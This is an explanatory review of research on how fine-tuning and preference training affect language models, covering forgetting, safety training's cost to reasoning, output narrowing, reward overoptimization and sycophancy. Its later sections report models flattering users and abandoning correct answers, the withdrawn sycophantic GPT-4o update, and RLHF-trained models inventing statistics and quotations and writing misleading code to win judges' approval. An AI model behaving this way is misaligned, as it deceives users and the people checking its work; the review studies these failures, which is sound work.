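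The size of the average depends on what Thede and colleagues count as a loss. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma's score for length fell by 39.3% and its use of formatting, such as bullets and tables, by 46.5%, which some users would welcome. A model that declines a task with missing information isn't obviously worse than one that attempts it. The researchers accept that some of these changes are matters of taste or purpose. But the ranking doesn't depend on them, because supervised fine-tuning also harmed reasoning more than DPO did (−8.2% compared with −1.2% for Llama).

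All seven models had already been aligned by their developers, so these results apply to further training of aligned models. Supervised fine-tuning may do more damage in this setting because it trains a model that already answers well to imitate lower-quality answers. It should do less damage to a base model that has not been trained on good demonstrations. The same problem seems to have affected Qwen3-4B in the experiment with user conversations, where fine-tuning on older models' answers halved its AlpacaEval score.

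DPO may also have done less harm because it kept the models closer to their starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues linked greater distance from that point to forgetting. Even with matched data, the two methods can move a model different distances. A useful comparison would test them at points where they had improved legal performance by the same amount.

### When does preference training cause losses?

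Even in CapTrack, DPO made models worse at some tasks. It lowered scores in other languages by about 9% in some models. Llama models refused unsafe requests 7.1% less often after DPO on the legal mixture, and Qwen models got 5.3% worse at using tools, mainly in tasks that took several steps. Thede and colleagues also trained medium-sized models with GRPO. On average, scores fell about as much as with DPO, but some models got noticeably worse at following formats and instructions.

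*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando et al., 2024) found that running supervised fine-tuning and DPO one after the other makes a model forget some of what the first stage taught it. In their review of earlier work, Harmon and colleagues rate this loss as low, at about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

These losses are much smaller than InstructGPT's after PPO. One likely reason is that Thede and colleagues optimized less. They made a single pass through a fixed set of pairs, whereas InstructGPT was trained on 256,000 of its own answers under a weak KL penalty. When Lin and colleagues kept raising the reward over several rounds, their model's losses grew too. Preference training can therefore do a little damage or a lot, and we can't predict which from the algorithm alone.

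All the CapTrack models trained on the same preference mixture, which the researchers had prepared in advance, so the result can't be due to a model learning from its own output. People sometimes give that as the reason reinforcement learning does less harm to other abilities. Perhaps DPO does less harm than supervised fine-tuning because its loss depends only on the difference between two answers. Much of what the answers share, such as language and topic, cancels out, while supervised fine-tuning makes the model reproduce all of it. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

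### The cost of safety training to reasoning

Safety training can cause far larger losses on other tasks in reasoning models than in other models. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often teach them to do this by training on mathematics and science problems, which can weaken their refusals. An obvious way to restore the refusals is to fine-tune the finished model on harmful requests paired with safe replies.

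*Safety Tax*, a 2025 paper by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, measured how much this safety training reduced the other abilities of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. They compared two safety datasets, SafeChain, in which the safe replies include a full chain of thought, and DirectRefusal, in which the model thinks only briefly that it shouldn't answer and then refuses.

| Safety training | Harmful replies | Average accuracy on reasoning tests |
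|---|---|---|
| None | about 60% | about 63% |
| SafeChain | about 31% | about 56% |
| DirectRefusal | about 1% | about 32% |

The safer model lost roughly half its accuracy, while the one that kept most of its reasoning ability still gave harmful replies to almost a third of the requests. A plausible reason for the difference in accuracy is that DirectRefusal also teaches the model to stop thinking early, which makes it fail at hard mathematics problems. If so, the model may still be able to do each step but no longer reason for long enough to solve the whole problem.

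Both datasets were for supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment is not evidence against preference training. It also doesn't show that safety and reasoning are incompatible in general, because the safety training came last and its data contained no reasoning problems. A developer who trained for both together might lose much less.

### Has the model lost the ability or only stopped showing it?

The InstructGPT team also ran the tests with worked examples in the prompt. This provides a simple check, because a model whose score recovers with examples still had the ability.

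| Test, with examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |

Without examples, supervised fine-tuning cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8. With four example passages, the fine-tuned model did as well as GPT-3. It could still reason about a passage, but needed to see what kind of answer the test required. The loss after PPO is harder to explain this way, because even with examples about half of it remained on DROP, and nearly all of it on SQuADv2 and translation. PPO may have damaged these abilities, or it may have fixed the model's style so firmly that a few examples can't change it.

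Gains can also depend on the prompt. The larger Anthropic models did better after RLHF only when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, the base models caught up, which suggests that RLHF had mostly taught the models to understand a plain question. Harmon and colleagues likewise think that many of the gains from instruction tuning come from models using knowledge they already had.

They also found models that clearly had the answer but gave it in the wrong form. Asked who the president of the United States was, a Qwen model trained on code might reply with a program containing the name. Other models answered with a number when the instructions asked for a letter. Adding examples to the prompt removed most of the apparent forgetting in the code models. Even in mathematics, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics problems lost more questions (17.1%) than it gained (6.9%), and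 trouble with the multiple-choice format is a more likely cause than lost mathematical skill.

Kotha and colleagues proposed a general explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). On their account, a model first infers the task from the prompt, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The model then applies the wrong skill to an old task, although it still has the right one.

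CapTrack's results after a second round of training fit this account. Supervised fine-tuning on legal data lowered Llama's score for following instructions by 13.5%, and DPO then brought it back to within 1.7% of the original. The completeness of Llama's answers went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above. It seems more likely that the model had kept most of these skills than that the preference pairs retaught them from scratch.

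If ordinary prompts don't bring out an ability, it makes little difference to users whether the ability is lost or only hidden. The difference matters more to developers, because a hidden ability should need only a better prompt or a little training, while lost knowledge has to come from new data. Developers could test this directly by training the aligned model briefly on half of a benchmark and checking whether it recovers the answers it lost on the other half. If the questions test separate facts, a model that had forgotten the answers in the second half couldn't learn them from the first.

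## Does preference training narrow what a model writes?

Preference training usually narrows what a model writes, but the supervised fine-tuning that comes before it often narrows it more. This is a loss when a user wants variety, such as ten story ideas, but not when a question has one right answer, such as the boiling point of water.

### Measuring variety

So far, variety has meant how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. A model that tells the same joke every time it is asked for one about coffee has no variety of this kind. Variety across prompts is how much a model's answers to different prompts differ. A model lacks it if, for example, it invents many plots but names most of its heroes Elias.

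The same measures of diversity work for answers to one prompt and for answers pooled from many prompts. The simplest is the number of distinct phrases of a given length divided by the total number of phrases of that length. This score can be high even when the answers make the same point in different words, so researchers also convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and take one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors.

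Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use collision probability, the chance that two answers drawn independently are the same:

C = Σ p(y)²

If a model gives three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the probability C that two independent samples match is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The inverse of C, here about 2.6, is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would match as often. Two long texts almost never match exactly, so researchers replace exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1, or compare only one element of each text.

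Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages from text or picture prompts, and compared the characters' names. Two characters chosen at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, as if the model chose from only about 14 equally common names.

### Random numbers, games and poems

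West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks that require unpredictable output. They compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four aligned versions of each: three from the Tülu 3 recipe (after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after the full recipe) and Meta's own Llama-Instruct.

The researchers first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were not quite uniform, but the aligned models' answers were roughly ten times further from uniform, or worse, by chi-squared divergence. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, so alignment seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones, and adjusting the sampling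 temperature, which makes output more or less random, didn't remove the problem.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the larger Tülu versions used the numbers more evenly than their base model did. But they avoided repeating numbers, which isn't random either. Ten random numbers from this range contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while all the aligned models most often produced none.

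In rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, a predictable player loses. West and Potts had the models play against a program that was given the probability of each move and chose the best reply. The table shows net scores, the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
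| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best throughout, but their play was still far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, they typically gave their most likely move a probability of about 50%, while the larger Llama-Instruct gave its most likely move a probability close to 100% in some rounds. Aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. An ordinary opponent can't see a model's probabilities, so the models would do better in a normal game than these scores suggest.

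In the last task, models wrote four-line poems on everyday topics. For each of four topics, people compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five from each of three 70-billion-parameter models (the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu 3). The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics but never the one judged most pleasant. It wrote people's favourite poem on one topic, but its poems generally ranked low for preference. Across all the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. These figures are rough because there were only four topics, but they suggest that training on preferences would favour pleasant poems over original ones.

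West and Potts also found that models with higher scores on a popular set of benchmarks tended to do worse on the study's tasks. They raise the possibility of a fundamental trade-off, but the correlation is weak evidence for one because it covers only ten models, all built from the same two base models. Alignment may simply raise benchmark scores and separately make models more predictable.

### The branching factor

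Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many next tokens a model seriously considers as it writes. Their branching factor is

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the model's output and N is its length in tokens. If a model chose among four equally likely tokens at every step, B would be 4. This is in effect the model's perplexity on its own text.

In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, alignment divided the branching factor by two to five overall. The drop was largest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to about 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion likely openings and the aligned model about six. All these figures leave out rarer choices, because the researchers sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

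The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, even in base models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Models therefore become more predictable as they continue their own text, and alignment makes them more predictable still.

Alignment may mostly steer a model towards predictable kinds of text that it could already write. To test this, researchers had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write answers, with a small aligned model supplying single words where the base model was unsure. Most of these words came near the start of the answer, and the base model's branching factor soon dropped. An opening such as "Sure" signals a particular kind of answer, which makes the rest easier to predict.

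### How the objective narrows output

The optimal model under RLHF weights each output exponentially by its reward, so small differences in reward can become large differences in how often the model produces each output. Suppose a reference model tells two jokes equally often, and 60% of judges prefer the first while 40% prefer the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first joke's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.1, the optimal model tells the first joke 98% of the time.

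A small amount of optimisation can widen the output instead. In the earlier example with three answers, the reference model gave them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, an effective number of 2.2. At β = 1 this rises to 3.0, because the best answers were the rare ones. It then falls to 2.0 at β = 0.5, and to 1 as β approaches zero. So the objective is certain to narrow the output only when the reward has enough weight and one answer scores highest.

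### Typicality bias in the data

Human judges' preferences can also narrow what a model writes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychology research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read.

To model this, they use the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and write the reward as

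r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. In the RLHF optimum, the middle term contributes

exp((α/β) log π_ref(y|x)) = π_ref(y|x)^(α/β)

The optimum already contains π_ref once, so the powers add up. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt and disappears in the rescaling, which leaves

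π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already common. Suppose three answers are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of answers falls from 2.6 to 2.0. A perfectly accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, because it would reproduce the judges' bias.

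*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and finds that people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

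However, the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised, in which case part of α measures quality rather than bias.

We also can't put the estimate directly into the formula, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the power is only about 1.06, which has roughly the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.95. The evidence that judges favour typical text is fairly good, but I don't think it shows that this bias causes most of the narrowing.

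Replacing human judges with models doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges also favor text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, instead of a single joke. When asked for a single joke, the model may give the most likely one every time, but the most likely reply to a request for five is a list of different jokes.

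The table shows variety in the meaning of 30 answers per prompt, averaged over several models. A score of 100 would be the maximum.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning, then five answers with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

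Much of the gain comes from asking for a list of answers. For jokes, asking for a list added 28.8 points, and also asking for probabilities added only 3.7 more. Human raters saw the same pattern for jokes, but for stories they noticed a difference only when the request included probabilities. Smaller models wrote somewhat worse when they were asked for several answers at once, and larger models lost less quality.

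*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking models for probabilities along with their answers on simple questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible ones when asked for all of them and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method recovers about two thirds of the base model's variety, so the aligned model must have kept much of that variety, even though ordinary requests don't bring it out. But each request is separate, so a name that appears once in every list will still appear in every story. Mozo Quesada and colleagues dealt with this by counting the names a model had already used. They had the model write each story with blanks for the names, then suggest five sets of names with probabilities, and they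 favoured the sets with less common names. The chance of two characters sharing a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Simply banning the most common names made the model overuse others.

### Which training stage narrows output most?

Early evidence suggested that reinforcement learning can narrow what a model writes. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models that had then also been trained with RLHF. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the results, PPO made the models' summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety when the models followed general instructions.

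Later studies that include the base model find that supervised fine-tuning often has a larger effect than preference training. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on story writing after each stage. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. With 13 billion parameters, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. In a third set of models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO. A version of DPO that kept collecting preferences on the model's new answers avoided part of the second drop.

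In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested 15 random choices, such as rolling a die, with 100 different phrasings of each. The base models' answers depended heavily on the phrasing. After supervised fine-tuning, a model gave nearly the same distribution of answers whatever the phrasing, and this distribution closely matched one the base model had produced for a particular phrasing. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on options that were already common. The pattern held for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, except when the models chose a number from 1 to 500.

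Other results conflict with this. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Skobelev and colleagues cite one by Karouzos and colleagues in which the stage that reduced variety differed between model families. The results differ even between the two games that West and Potts used. In hide-and-seek, the Tülu models lost 45 to 52 points from supervised fine-tuning and another 32 to 36 from DPO. In rock-paper-scissors, they lost only 4 to 6 points from supervised fine-tuning and 9 to 13 from DPO.

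Supervised fine-tuning also comes first, when the model's output has the most variety to lose, so these comparisons may overstate its effect relative to DPO. Training a base model directly with DPO would be a fairer test. Still, preference training usually narrows the output further but often isn't the main cause of the narrowing.

The content of the training data also matters. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces a common story pattern, in which a man named Elias keeps a lighthouse, to specific training documents. Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted 3,053 such stories in one open model's post-training data. A model that learns from thousands of these stories may repeat the pattern even if nobody prefers it.

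### Evidence against a general collapse

Lake and colleagues argued in 2024 that an aligned model may combine what several base-model answers would have said separately. When asked why the Roman Empire fell, a base model might cite invasions in one answer and inflation in the next, while an aligned model mentions both every time. The aligned model's answers vary less, but a reader learns more from each one. This can't explain the results for random numbers or character names, because each of those answers contains only one choice.

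Models can also be more varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with people on three large opinion surveys. They divided each model's collision probability by that of real respondents from the same demographic group, so a ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are less varied than people's. The median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three models and close to 1 for the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B. On programming problems, both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, while the programs from both Qwen models were less alike.

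Fine-tuning on people's answers corrected the models' answers both on surveys where they had been too narrow and on surveys where they had been too varied. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. With few examples, though, Qwen3.5-2B first became much narrower, reaching a ratio of 2.2 on one survey. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't always narrow a model, because it moves the model towards the training data, which may be more or less varied than the model.

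The researchers also proved a link between variety and prediction. If p is the distribution of human answers and q is the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence here is the model's cross-entropy on human answers minus the lowest possible value. If it is 0.01 nats, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that predicts people's answers almost perfectly must therefore produce almost the same variety of answers as people do. This study included no base models, so it can't show how much of the initial mismatch came from alignment.

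Some narrowing also occurs without a language model. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three aligned models predict how individual Taiwanese voters would answer survey questions. Depending on the model, the predictions had 67% to 85% of the spread of the real answers. Predictions from a random forest, a much simpler statistical method, had 72%. Any method that makes its best guess from limited information will tend to miss unusual answers. But on the question of independence or unification with China, two of the language models gave answers that were more spread out than those of real voters.

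### When is narrowing a problem?

Narrowing helps when a task has one right answer. Yang and colleagues tested models on science and mathematics questions with different sampling settings. When they switched from the default to the most random setting, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the aligned version's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Random sampling hurt the aligned model less because it had fewer unlikely tokens to pick from. The benefit was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the aligned version lost 12.5 points and the base model lost 17.

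More variety isn't always better in creative writing either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that raising the sampling temperature makes text only slightly more novel but considerably less coherent. West and Potts's contests suggest that people who want one pleasant poem may be better off with an aligned model.

The harm is clearer when many people use the same model. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people who had AI help wrote stories that readers rated more highly. But those stories were also more alike, which no single writer would have noticed from their own work.

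Narrow output is also a problem when it becomes training data. *Verbalized Sampling* tested this by having GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics questions, having another model solve them, and fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the results. When GPT-4.1 wrote the questions one at a time, average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 27.2% to 26.1%. When it wrote five at a time and gave each a probability, accuracy rose to 32.7%.

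Simulating people and playing competitive games also require variety, because always giving the same answer is wrong even if most people would choose it. A program can call a random number generator, but randomizing a choice is harder when it is part of a longer negotiation. West and Potts point out that predictability may even improve safety here, since a model that can't bluff well is less useful for deception.

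## Does training for approval make answers less accurate or confidence less reliable?

Training for approval tends to make answers more accurate when judges can check them, but it can make them less accurate otherwise. Either way, it often makes a model's confidence less reliable.

RLHF can reward a false answer because a judge approves of it or because the reward model wrongly predicts that a judge would. Stronger optimisation makes both errors more common, because it favours answers whose scores are too high.

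### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the reward model's part in this. New human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

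They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Both ways, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fit the gold score R well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, whose average score is set to zero. The constant α determines how much the score gains from moving away from the starting model, and β determines how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy.

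For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the whole curve. The table uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, where the decline after it is more gradual because log d grows slowly. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000.

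Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, any gain in the proxy score raises the gold score by half as much on average, so the gold score never falls. The proxy's errors must therefore have some other pattern, such as being larger for unusual answers.

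Larger proxies and more labels both raised gold scores, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula includes the amount of preference data and has an R² of 97% to 99%.

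In all of these experiments, the judge is a model whose judgments are treated as correct by definition. The experiments show how far a reward model can depart from its judge, but they don't measure human judges' errors.

### Agreeing with the user

Judges may approve of answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with a user's views, even when they are wrong, sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged like this. When a user tentatively suggested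 a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest fall for Llama 2.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether preference data rewards this. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6%. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

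A user may be right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
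|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the claims deserve agreement. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most where it was least appropriate, so it matters a lot who judges and what the developer asks them.

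A weak preference in the data can become a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that at the RLHF optimum the probability of agreeing with a user's mistake changes by

Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

Here A is 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, the covariance is over the reference model's answers, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing answers all score 0.5 more than correcting ones. The optimal model then agrees 40% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. If agreeing answers score 0.5 less instead, it agrees 8% of the time at β = 0.5. The effect is small if the reference model almost never agrees.

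To find out which case is more common, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took questions in which a user states or hints at a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

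So on most questions, reward models give higher scores to answers that correct the user, which may explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat their mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model began to repeat users' mistakes more often and to slant its feedback towards their tastes more often. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have caused some of it.

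Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 misconceptions, from easy to hard. For each one, they wrote a persuasive answer supporting it by keeping the best of 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's reward model scored this answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the persuasive answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no stake in being told they were right and chose wrongly because they couldn't tell which answer was true.

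The problem persists in newer models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 work in which models from seven families agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

Replacing human judges with models doesn't necessarily help. In the same study, researchers trained a small Llama model on a model judge's scores. Instructions that stressed values such as empathy led to 3 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. But the researchers chose those values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

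### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

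The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

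This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product. Trial users liked the model, but their approval was a poor guide to whether it served them well. The case is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

### Answers that mislead people who try to check

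A thumbs-up takes a second. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested judges who were trying to find the right answer and earned more money when they did. They used two tasks:

- In the reading task, taken from a dataset called QuALITY, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right.
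- In the programming task, taken from APPS, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote a program. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could write tests and run it.

The team used PPO to train two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and the other with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. Students in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. The judges then assessed answers to 250 questions per task from before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written them.

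| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, the readers' error rate passed 50%, which is worse than random guessing. The judges were making an effort. The readers used their full three minutes on both models' answers, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

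After training, the models were better at making wrong answers look correct. The reading model's arguments included invented statistics and quotations, and they no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the one written before RLHF passed 58.3%. Yet only the earlier program failed the student's first test.

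Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. This control shows that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The judges had three minutes, which was too short to read the whole 5,000-token passage. That takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. The programming reward was cruder than a real reward model, although it agreed with the students' verdicts nearly as well as the students agreed with one another. The error rates therefore don't carry over to other settings, but many people who judge model answers are also rushed.

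### When judges can check

Ouyang and colleagues found, by contrast, that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. TruthfulQA includes some questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, but the gain was as large on the rest.

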